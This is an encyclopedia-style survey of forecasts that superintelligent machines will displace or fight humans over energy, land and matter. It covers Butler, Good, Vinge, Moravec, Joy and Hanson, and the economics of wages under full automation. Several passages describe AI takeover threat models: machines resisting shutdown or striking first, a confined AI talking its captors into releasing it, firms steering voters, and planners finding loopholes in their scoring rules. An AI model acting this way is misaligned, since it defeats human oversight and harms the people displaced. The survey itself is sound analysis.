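# Predictions of conflict between humans and superintelligent machines over resources

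## What is predicted, and the argument behind it

Since 1863, writers have predicted that machines more capable than humans will compete with them for energy, matter and space, and that humans will lose some or all of what they live on. These writers include a novelist and several roboticists, mathematicians and economists, and they disagree about how the loss would happen. In some versions it happens without violence, and in one, fighting could start before the machines exist.

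Superintelligence here means a machine, or a population of machines, far more capable than humans at nearly every task that matters for gaining and using power, such as research, engineering, trade, persuasion, planning and combat. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because skill at chess alone does not bring power. The definition includes populations because several of the forecasts concern an economy of many millions of machines with no single machine in charge.

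Resources here are energy, matter, land and space, along with the computing hardware and money used to control them. Most of these are rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others. A kilowatt-hour used to run a data centre cannot also heat a house, for example. A mathematical proof is not rival, because any number of people can use it at once. Conflict over resources can arise only when they are rival and there is too little for everyone who wants them.

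Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals agree with those of humans. For conflict over resources, the most important part is whether a machine's goals include leaving humans enough to live on.

### Four forms of the prediction

The least violent form of the predicted conflict takes place in markets. In it, machines do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, and the firms that run on them compete for energy, matter and land, raising prices until humans cannot afford them. The roboticist Hans Moravec is the best-known author of this version. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), by Bill Joy, quoted it at length in *Wired* magazine and alarmed people, partly because Joy was chief scientist at a large computer company.

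In another version of the prediction, machines take the resources they need without paying for them, and humans happen to be in the way, much as frogs are when a construction firm drains a marsh. This version relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as survival and more resources, serve many different final goals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept a conditional form of the claim, that more resources, continued operation or greater freedom of action could be useful to a system even when none of them is its final goal. For this reason, they regard the question of whether AI will "hate humanity" as a distraction. They also warn that the claim does not imply that every capable system must seek power.

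Machines and humans might instead fight as rival powers. Each side would know that the other has aims of its own, and each could hurt the other. Humans would try to switch the machines off or take back the hardware and power stations the machines run on, and the machines would resist or strike first.

Finally, humans might fight each other over whether to build the machines. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts a war between people who want to build vastly intelligent machines and people determined to stop them.

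Competition, displacement and war are easy to confuse in these predictions. Competition means only that two parties seek a resource and one's use of it leaves less for the other, as with neighbouring trees and light. Displacement means that humans lose the resources they live on, with or without violence. War is organised violence between parties that treat each other as enemies. Of the three, only war requires hostility, and only in conduct, since two armies can fight over a river valley without much hatred on either side.

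War also requires an opponent that can fight back. If machines outclass humans as far as the word "superintelligence" implies, humans could offer little resistance, and the result would look more like forcible displacement than war. A war is most plausible while machines are strong enough to defy people but not yet strong enough to ignore them.

How much humans lose is a separate question from how they lose it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three extreme endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose all real influence over the future but possibly remain alive and even prosperous. Extinction is by far the hardest of these to argue for, because human populations live far apart and in very different circumstances, and a forecaster has to explain why every one of them would fail to adapt. Disempowerment need not involve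 a contest over resources. Joy reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which people let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines decide better, until turning them off would amount to suicide. Nobody takes anything from anyone in this scenario, and it is relevant to conflict over resources only because people in that position could do little if the machines later had a use for their land.

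### The argument in five premises

Most of these forecasts draw on one argument, which their authors seldom write out in full:

1. Machines will far exceed human ability.
2. They will want ever more resources.
3. What humans live on is among the things worth taking.
4. Taking it, or outbidding humans for it, will serve the machines better than sharing or going elsewhere.
5. They will not care enough about humans to refrain.

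If all five premises hold, humans lose the resources they live on. The forecast about indifferent machines requires each premise to be close to fully true. Machines that wanted only a little would have no reason to expand into human territory. If they could get what they wanted more easily from the asteroids, they would go there, and if they cared about people, they would hold back even when taking human resources benefited them. Alignment research is mostly an attempt to make premise 5 false by building machines that care about people, though limiting what a machine wants (premise 2) would also help.

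Because the argument has five premises, small disagreements about each one can lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. A reader who gives each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, for all five together. A reader who gives each 0.95 gets 77 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that evidence for one step in a causal chain ending in catastrophe does not automatically support the whole chain.

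The multiplication offers only limited reassurance, however, because "they" in premises 2 to 5 need not mean all machines, or even most. A single powerful system with endless wants and no concern for people would be enough if neither humans nor other machines could restrain it. The remaining forms of the prediction require even less.

The market form requires superior ability only at work. Machines must out-earn people, but they need not be better at military planning. No individual machine has to want more, because competition between firms can push up total demand for energy even if the machines want nothing, and the owners bidding for it could be human. The market form depends mostly on premise 3, that machines and humans draw on the same energy and land, and on the part of premise 4 that concerns price, because buying what humans use must be cheaper than building in a desert or in orbit.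 Premise 5 becomes very easy to meet, since buyers only have to decline to subsidise the poor. The market form also requires a condition missing from the list, that most humans own too little of the machine economy to live on its income.

A war between machines and humans requires a demanding version of premise 4. At least one side must expect to do better by fighting than by settling, even though fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Any concern the machines have for people must also be too weak to outweigh the expected gain. War does not require overwhelming superiority, as noted above, or unlimited wants. A machine with a modest goal and a fixed need for electricity may still fight if people plan to cut off its supply.

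The war among humans requires enough people to believe that such machines are possible and to split into two camps over what the machines would do and whether the risk is worth taking. None of the five premises has to be true. A sound proof that the machines would be kind and easily satisfied would prevent this war only if both camps accepted it.

### Early versions, 1863 to 1997

The earliest well-known version is by Samuel Butler, an English writer who accepted premise 1 but rejected much of the rest. Butler spent four years in New Zealand and, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machine evolution, obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves by human selection,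 and concluded that people were creating their own successors and would eventually become "the inferior race".

Butler's machines, though, enjoy "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants", and human attendants feed them. He expected them to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need humans to fuel them, repair them and build their offspring. He thought this last only until machines could reproduce for themselves, and that humans had an interest in helping them do so. Yet he ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. This is the only war in the letter, and humans would start it against machines that had not attacked them. It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant the call.

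Butler offered no mechanism for premise 1 beyond the general pace of invention. By the mid-twentieth century, people who worked with computers had begun to propose one. In 1951, Alan Turing described machines that learn and improve until, "at some stage", people should expect them to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the argument its standard form in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

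The reasoning shows that a loop exists, but not how fast it runs or where it stops, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and it did not. He also did not predict a conflict. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

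Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had not addressed the disturbing consequence of his idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "the human era" would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought outlawing the research would fail because every advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else develops the technology first. He thought confinement would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times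 more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to their release.

Vinge named physical extinction as one possible outcome. He based this on an analogy with the way humans treat animals, not on any calculation about energy or land. The analogy bears on premise 5 and hardly at all on premises 3 and 4. On premise 5, he also reported Good's hopeful suggestion that every being should treat its inferiors as it would like its superiors to treat it. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

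Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, came closer to predicting a contest between rival powers in *March of the Machines* (1997). He held that a machine takeover was almost inevitable and that selection would bring it about. Businesses automate because it is profitable, and armies give their weapons more autonomy because their rivals do. Among machines that can modify themselves, those that drift towards a "will to survive" resist being turned off, so ambitious machines can accumulate without anyone designing them to be ambitious. Warwick added that machines, unlike brains, can expand practically without limit and can spread into space. This supports premise 2 but weakens premise 4, since a machine that can live in space has somewhere else to go.

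In a *New Statesman* review, John Durant complained that Warwick wrote as if a chess computer had let its human opponent win on purpose. Two other reviewers, the Russian physiologists V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, objected that humans could turn other machines against any that rebelled. Their objection is stronger, though it assumes that the other machines would stay on the human side. The publisher's 1997 promise of robots with the brain power of cats within five years has held up worst.

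### Machine ability in late 2026

There is now considerable evidence on premise 1, but it is mixed. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after eleven weeks at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that on well-defined tasks Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself. That resembles an early stage of Good's loop, although Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still mostly assists human researchers. Outsiders cannot check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones'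 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Models seem weaker at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites in-house data from OpenAI and Google in which AI systems manage far shorter pieces of real research work than the benchmark trends imply. Noam Brown of OpenAI claims that the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), agrees that it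 solves extremely hard problems but finds that it often cannot work out what the user wanted. Superhuman ability in some domains is far beyond anything Vinge could point to in 1993, but it falls short of superiority at nearly every task that matters for power.

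## Hans Moravec: displacement by superior competitors

Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the market version of the prediction in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in several essays written between them. He expected robots to keep humanity in comfort for a long time, and did not think it would be a tragedy if robots eventually replaced humanity.

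### How robot firms would price people out

Moravec makes the argument in only a few sentences of *Robot*, and Joy reprinted them. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot firms competing with each other for matter, energy and space would "incidentally" price people out of the necessities of life.

Some invented numbers make the mechanism clearer. A family rents a hectare of land and grows food on it worth $3,000 a year. A robot firm could cover the same hectare with solar panels and processors and earn $40,000 a year. Other robot firms could do so too, so they bid the rent up towards $40,000 and the family has to leave. (If the family owned the hectare, the same bidding would make it rich.)

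Nobody in this story dislikes the family, and the robots need not know it exists. Kindness would not help much, because a firm that set land aside for people would earn less than its rivals and, in a completely free market, would eventually lose out to them. Kind robots could protect people only if they could also restrain faster-growing firms.

Six years earlier, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) had given a different reason why robots could make humans poor. Moravec argued that a service economy works because many of its customers earn their money in farming and manufacturing. Once robots take over those industries, service workers lose that income, since robots do not pay for haircuts or theatre tickets. Food and manufactured goods become very cheap, but people still cannot buy them. In the extreme case, which he called ridiculous, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that no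 consumer can afford.

In the 1993 version, people go without because they have no income, and in the 1999 version because land and energy cost too much. Which happens depends on who buys from the robot firms. If only ordinary people do, their poverty keeps demand weak, and the firms have little reason to compete for land. Land and energy become too expensive for people only if someone else wants the firms' output, such as a few very rich owners, or robot firms that buy from each other to grow. Moravec assumes this growth in the free-market passage, but it is the step that most needs an argument.

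### What happened to South America's mammals

Moravec supported the passage with an argument from biology, writing that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, which the sea once cut off. Marsupials (mammals that typically carry their young in pouches) lived there, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems came in from the north, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials.

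Biologists call this episode the Great American Biotic Interchange, and Moravec's account of it has not held up well. The southern animals were not all marsupials. According to a 2015 review, *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange*, the ancestors of the capybara and its rodent relatives reached South America about 41 million years ago and monkeys about 26 million years ago. Both are placentals, as are sloths, armadillos and anteaters. All of these groups still live there, and so do opossums, which are marsupials.

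Moravec's timing is also wrong, by a factor of about a thousand. The land bridge was completed around 3 million years ago, but *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, published in 2025, cites evidence that animals crossed earlier. *In the Wake of Invasion*, a study of South American rodents, dates the arrival of ground sloths in North America to about 9 million years ago, that of a raccoon relative in South America to about 7.3 million, and the start of the main waves to about 2.7 million. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* describes how the waves came and went with sea level and the ice ages. Several of the most famous southern animals lived alongside the newcomers for most of that time. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models in South American Pleistocene*, a paper from July 2026, dates the extinction of the giant sloth *Megatherium*,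 the armoured *Glyptodon* and the hoofed *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia* to between 12,900 and 11,700 years ago.

Recent studies do not support Moravec's argument even in its strongest case, the sparassodonts, a group of South American predators closely related to marsupials. Biologists had proposed that placental carnivores outcompeted them, because sparassodonts began to die out faster during the period when those carnivores reached South America, between 9 and 3 million years ago. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (2022) found that the diversity of placental carnivores had no effect on the rates at which sparassodont species arose and died out. A 2024 paper on the sabre-toothed species is titled *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species*. Fossils are patchy, and a missing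 correlation cannot rule competition out, but superior competition is not the accepted cause.

One fact in Moravec's favour is that more than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only about 10 per cent of North American genera have southern ancestors, as *In the Wake of Invasion* reports. The northern lineages clearly did better, but this does not mean they displaced southern animals, because an immigrant lineage that splits into many new genera raises the northern share without any southern loss. Proposed explanations for the imbalance include differences between the continents in land area, available habitat and the animals each had at the start.

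Researchers attribute the extinction of the giant sloths and other large South American animals to human activity, a changing climate or both, and the evidence does not yet settle the question. If human hunters were responsible, then a far more intelligent newcomer did wipe out large animals in South America, though by killing them rather than outcompeting them. Moravec mentioned in passing that humans have affected countless species in the same way, and he would have done better to build on that example than on the marsupials. The comparison would still be limited, because Moravec thought people could design robots, tax them and own shares in them, and sloths could do nothing similar to humans.

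### Pensions, votes and laws inside the machines

After the free-market passage in *Robot*, Moravec wrote that people probably have "some breathing room", because real markets are not completely free and governments can tax. He had set out the details in 1993.

Moravec suggested that the government distribute corporate taxes from robot companies to the public as a pension. In the United States, this could happen through social security, by gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He expected voters to insist on something like this, since a majority who lived by selling services would not tolerate rule by a few hereditary capitalists who did no work. James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had proposed an alternative in the early 1980s, in which every citizen would get stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec compared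 the resulting life to that in the Gulf oil states, where oil money buys foreign labour and supports the citizens.

The pensions would last only as long as humans controlled the tax laws, so only humans would ever be allowed to vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds "in disenfranchised bondage", because enslaving a human takes force, whereas an engineer can build a robot that enjoys the role.

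Moravec also wanted the law built into how the companies make decisions, because a tax law is of little use against a company much cleverer than the tax office. In his design, powerful planning modules would predict the outcome of each course of action, and much simpler modules would score the outcomes as good or bad, using criteria dictated by lawmakers. He compared this to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that make a robot put human safety first, then obedience, then its own survival. His version would be much longer, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and anti-trust provisions and weights to settle conflicts between them. A company built like this would have "no desire to cheat", though he admitted that it might interpret the laws creatively and that they would need a period of tuning.

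This is alignment under another name, and the tuning is most of the problem. Moravec gave half a sentence to the difficulty, which is that a planner far more powerful than the module that scores its plans will find outcomes that score well but that the lawmakers never imagined.

Moravec did expect some failures, since an accident or a malicious person might produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. "Police" clauses in the core laws would then make the law-abiding companies act together against it, by refusing it services or, if necessary, by force. Anti-trust rules would break up any company that grew too large, so that no rogue could be stronger than all the rest combined. Warwick's Russian reviewers also had the idea of using machines against other machines. Moravec, unlike them, gives a reason for the other machines to stay loyal, which is that the core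 laws are built into them, but those laws would already have failed in the rogue.

The last part of Moravec's remedy concerns people who want to become robots. No corporate law would bind such a person, who could grow into something very dangerous. Moravec thought a ban would drive the practice underground and lead to "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities discovered it. His compromise was to let people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being, including police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom and enough money to set up a homestead in space. Voters might let an emigrant leave behind a copy, psychologically modified to prefer staying.

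Moravec briefly noted two further problems. He expected large countries to matter less and local "tribes" to collect the taxes and share them out. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away, and unless the tribes agreed on a minimum rate, they would have to undercut each other and pensions would shrink.

The other, worse problem is that the companies, to sell their products, would build ever more detailed models of human psychology and steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set taxes, which Moravec expected to be the companies' largest expense. A company that can persuade people to buy things can presumably persuade them to cut its taxes, and only the laws in its own mind would stop it. Voting would therefore add little protection beyond those laws. A year later, Moravec (1994) repeated the whole remedy in a shorter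 restatement, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, but left out both problems.

### Competition in space and the way back to Earth

The high taxes and tight rules that protect people on Earth would also push the companies' largest and most dangerous research into space, where Moravec expected energy and raw material to be cheap. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could grow into a facility of almost any size. Some of these outposts would outlive the companies that founded them. Moravec called these outposts, along with former humans who had emigrated, "Exes". They would fill the rest of the solar system with superintelligences that no voters supervised and that had no obligations to people. The ex-humans would never have had the built-in laws, and the ex-companies would start with them but keep redesigning themselves, so the laws would matter less and less.

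The Exes would compete, and one that fell behind its neighbours would probably "be eaten", its matter, energy and useful thoughts used for another's goals. Yet Moravec expected few fights, because superintelligent beings could foresee how most conflicts would end and settle them in advance through surrenders, compromises, joint ventures or mergers. They would also care about their reputations. A human can keep up personal relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions of others, so a cheat would soon run out of partners.

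This is a reasonable argument that Exes of similar strength would keep the peace, but it is much less reassuring for anyone weak. Both sides can prefer a surrender to destruction even if it leaves the loser with almost nothing. Reputation protects people only if other Exes would think badly of one that took apart a human town.

Moravec did not expect humans to be safe on Earth forever. He wrote that being eaten might be routine for those who "dally too long on slow Earth" before becoming Exes, and he compared the few who might escape to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. He suggested expanding the police clauses to provide for a planetary defence. But the defenders would be Earth's tame, heavily taxed companies, and he predicted that the space frontier would develop faster than they did.

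Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) gives a reason for the Exes to come back. As machines spread, the undeveloped frontier shrinks, and success depends on making better use of the matter within reach. The best use is computation. Moravec estimated that a human mind fits into 10^15 bits and that a simulated body and surroundings need a thousand times more, which makes 10^18 bits per person and 10^24 for a city of a million. The solar system contains about 10^56 atoms. If every 100 atoms stored one bit, it could hold 10^54 bits, or 10^30 such cities. By that standard, a planet with only a few billion people on its surface wastes almost all of its matter.

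He presented these ideas at the NASA symposium where Vinge gave his paper on the singularity, and Marc Millis of NASA took notes on the discussion. In one scenario, the machines make a deal with humanity in which they get all of Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and people get an "improved" synthetic world to live in. According to the notes, Moravec assumed that machines would inherit a competitive drive because people had designed them to win in markets. Audience members doubted that such a drive would last in practically immortal beings. One suggestion was that the machines might become addicted to pleasures of their own making and leave everyone else alone.

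Moravec's 1993 essay contains a better answer, which is that selection works even if only some machines are ambitious. Contented machines fall behind and others absorb them, so the ambitious ones remain. This is in tension with his prediction of peace, though, because the more reliably Exes respect each other's territory, the longer a contented one can survive and the weaker the pressure to expand.

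Moravec saw the machines as humanity's offspring, hence the title *Mind Children*, and did not consider being displaced by them a defeat. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing the long retirement of "the entire original-model human race". He also expected the machines to keep some human traits. Each Ex would have a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, with ex-companies keeping much of corporate law and ex-humans keeping their ordinary decency, if only because decency is useful over a very long life. However, he expected these constitutions to evolve by selection, so a trait would last only while it was useful. Someone could also agree that the machines are humanity's children and still object to being displaced by them.

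### Joining the machines

Transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits, have another answer to the conflict. If people become machines, there are no longer two sides to compete. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this case in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where humans gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Bill Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

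Moravec had speculated in *Mind Children* about replacing every part of the body and brain with something better. *Pigs in Cyberspace* describes the steps. A person first controls a distant robot through a harness that relays the robot's sensations. Later, electronics connect directly to the nerves, making the harness, the sense organs and most of the body unnecessary. As the brain begins to fail, artificial parts replace it bit by bit, until the whole mind is a pattern in a machine. The result is usually called an upload, a working copy of a human mind run on a computer. Moravec called the process downloading.

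The same essay contains a serious objection to this escape. Uploads would have to earn enough to pay for memory and computing time. A human mind would be hampered by its simulated body, while the artificial minds it competed with would need no body. By Moravec's figures, the body and its surroundings take up 99.9 per cent of the storage. To save money, the upload would drop the body simulation, then replace some of its thought processes with better programs bought from the AIs, and keep going until what remained "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Humans would therefore still lose the competition for resources after uploading, because memory and processors, like land and food, are limited, and one mind's use of them leaves less for others.

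Joy similarly worried that the robots "would in no sense be our children". Merging solves even less for people who stay human. It does not lower the price of land or energy, and every neighbour who uploads becomes another competitor with a machine's abilities. Moravec's rule that people who upload must leave Earth deals with this as long as somebody can enforce it.

### Joy's essay and Bringsjord's reply

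Joy came across *Robot* at about the time he was reading Kurzweil, and tried out passages from both books on his friends. His essay was the cover story of *Wired* in April 2000 and "created quite a rumble in high-tech circles", according to Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us--Revisited* (2015). Joy quoted Moravec's remark about breathing room, but he reduced the built-in law to a clause about requiring robots to be "nice" and summed up Moravec's view as "humans clearly face extinction". Many readers must have encountered the argument in this form, without most of the remedy.

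Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and giving up some of the research behind them. He modeled this on the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The precedent is weak for Moravec's problem, because a robot that works more cheaply than a person makes its owner money. Joy himself warned that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with so many commercial uses.

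The extropians, a libertarian transhumanist movement, answered Joy within weeks on their website. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) complained that he cited only Moravec on the dangers of AI, perhaps because Moravec's view was "the most frightening available", and that he never discussed Kurzweil's more plausible scenario, in which humans merge with machines. The second complaint is unfair, since Joy spent several paragraphs on merging and rejected it.

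Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, later argued that Joy's case about robots fails to show that the future is dark. He objected in particular to an assumption he found in Joy, Moravec and Hillis, that a person is ultimately software and can move from one body to another. He thought no outside description had captured what it feels like to be someone, so nothing could reassure a person about to be uploaded that they would survive. He added that if the mind were a computation, fifty years of work should have been enough to build one, yet computers still could not talk as well as a sharp toddler. Language models now can, but Bringsjord said his case against Joy did not depend on that point.

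Bringsjord's objection to uploading does little to weaken Moravec's market argument. A robot firm can outbid a family for its land even if robots feel nothing and no one can upload their mind. If Bringsjord is right, people have one fewer way to escape this competition, which would continue as before.

Bringsjord argued that people should fear what some humans will do with robots. *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006) warned that if robots in hospitals, police forces and armies behave immorally, "we are killed, or worse". He wanted to use formal logic so that engineers could know in advance that a robot will act ethically, from reasons they can read in plain English. This resembles Moravec's idea of building law into corporate minds. It would do more against a murderous robot than against an ordinary commercial one, because paying the highest rent for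 farmland breaks no rule in most codes of ethics.

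## Wages, property and energy prices when machines do all the work

Moravec did not work out how far wages would fall or what would stop the fall. Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and later became an economist, tried to answer both questions in *Extropy*, the extropians' magazine. Moravec and Vinge commented on his drafts.

### Copies that work for less

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would be harder than copying an existing mind. Engineers could make an upload by modelling each small unit of a brain, without understanding how the brain works as a whole. Anyone with enough hardware could then copy the upload, and the copy would need no childhood or training.

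Hanson's example is a contract lawyer. She allows a copy of herself to be made if she expects it to earn enough to find life worth living. An investor lends the copy the price of its computer and body. Suppose, using invented figures, that lawyers earn $100,000 a year in fees and a copy can get by on $10,000, including its loan payments. Investors keep funding copies as long as fees stay well above $10,000, and competition between the copies pushes fees down towards that level. Once fees fall below $20,000, a human lawyer who needs that much for food and rent can no longer live on legal work.

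A few willing uploads are enough to cause this, because each can be copied any number of times. Hanson thought a large fraction of contract lawyers might be copies of one person. Investors would look for capable people who valued life even when it was hard, and those people's values would soon dominate. He expected uploads to give up any comfort that did not pay for itself, but not to become as poor as possible, because those that copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run.

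Total wealth would still rise, because the economy would have many more workers. The gains would go to people who owned land, company shares or loans made to uploads. Hanson thought someone with a typical mix of these assets could stop working and keep getting richer. He advised readers to move their wealth into mutual funds and real estate, and to sell fractions of their future wages. This advice works only if people follow it early, because a buyer who expects wages to collapse will pay very little for a share of them. Many people also own almost nothing except their ability to work.

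Hanson expected some of these people to demand help from politicians. He preferred taxing uploads to banning them. He thought a ban would only delay the change and make it more sudden, because hardware would be cheaper by the time someone broke the ban. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

On the extropians' mailing list, Hanson (2000) predicted that uploads would undercut human wages before most people could afford to upload themselves. Robert Bradbury replied that the hardware would take a while to become cheap enough, and that uploads would have to compete with technologically augmented humans. So far, AI has arrived and nobody has been uploaded. Hanson's wage argument mostly still applies, because it depends on minds being cheap to copy, whatever their origin. If anything, AI would push wages lower,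 since a program that does not care about its standard of living needs no income beyond the cost of its hardware and power.

### Shared law instead of shared values

Hanson later argued that humans should worry less about whether machines share their values and more about whether both live under the same law. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises his view as humans living on retirement income from what they own. Hanson compared humans to retirees choosing a country, who want low prices and protection from theft and can live happily among people with quite different values. If machines settled disputes among themselves under the same law they used with humans, they would have a reason to preserve it.

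The philosopher David Chalmers's ideal was to prove that AI systems, and any systems they built, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thought it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to keep specific loyalties, and to enforce those contracts.

A reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, points out that shared values could give humans far more than trade does. A machine that wanted people to be happy would work for them without payment. The argument about law also has a gap, because machines may need property law among themselves but could have it without extending it to humans, just as slave-owning societies enforced contracts between owners and gave slaves no protection. Humans' ability to do anything about this depends on their bargaining power, which Mohseni expects them to lose.

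Even if everyone obeys property law, it protects only people who own something. Everyone else needs wages or transfers, so it matters how much a human could earn when machines are better at every job.

### Comparative advantage

The best-known argument that humans would keep well-paid jobs relies on comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if others are better at the task. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time away from his deals.

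Smith then applies this to AI. Suppose an amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, using it for medicine wastes $1,000. So it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human, even though the machine is five times better at it.

The example depends on computing staying scarce. Suppose companies build so much of it that its best remaining use brings in only $500. An appointment with a machine doctor then costs $500 and produces $1,000 in value. If five human appointments can replace one machine appointment, the human doctor can charge at most a fifth of the machine's price, or $100. If they cannot, because patients prefer one correct diagnosis to five doubtful ones, the human may earn nothing from medicine.

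Smith expected this reply and rejected it. He argues that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses, so the cost of diverting it to other work rises "without limit". By contrast, in the economist Pascual Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the value of an extra unit of computing settles at a constant as computing grows, and wages settle with it. For Smith to be right, people would have to keep finding more valuable uses for AI as quickly as companies add computers, and he gives no strong reason to expect this.

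Comparative advantage is also a poor guide to how much people earn. It implies that there is some task for which a human gives up less other output than a machine does, but the wage for that task could be too low to live on.

### Wages fall to the cost of a replacement machine

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages directly. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. The model divides all work into small tasks of varying complexity. Humans can do every task, and machines can do those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

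While many tasks remain that only humans can do, workers are the bottleneck and wages are high. As automation advances, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Beyond a certain point, there are so many of them that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Output is then

Y = A(K + L)

where L is the number of workers, K is the stock of machines, measured by how many workers they can replace, and A is how much each produces. One more worker adds A to output, exactly as one more machine does, so the wage equals the rent on a machine that does the same work.

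With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, the wage starts at about 1.4 units and falls to 0.5 once machines can do everything, while output grows by 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages also collapse in this case, but they recover from about the ninth year because investors have built enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

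The outlook is worse if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or sunlight. Calling this fixed resource M, output after the collapse becomes

Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1−α)

with α below 1. Each extra machine now has less of M to work with, so the rent on machines falls as their number grows, and the wage falls with it. It stops only when the rent is too low for anyone to invest in more machines, which happens at 0.14 with the same assumptions about depreciation and patience. In a simulation where M receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years, and human labour loses its scarcity after 25, even though some tasks always remain that only humans can do.

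Restrepo reaches a similar result differently. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must keep expanding to grow, from supplementary work, which it can leave at a fixed level. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and live performance might be supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, although humans may work alongside them. A worker can then earn no more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. This limit applies even to supplementary jobs that only humans do, since firms would automate those jobs if workers charged more.

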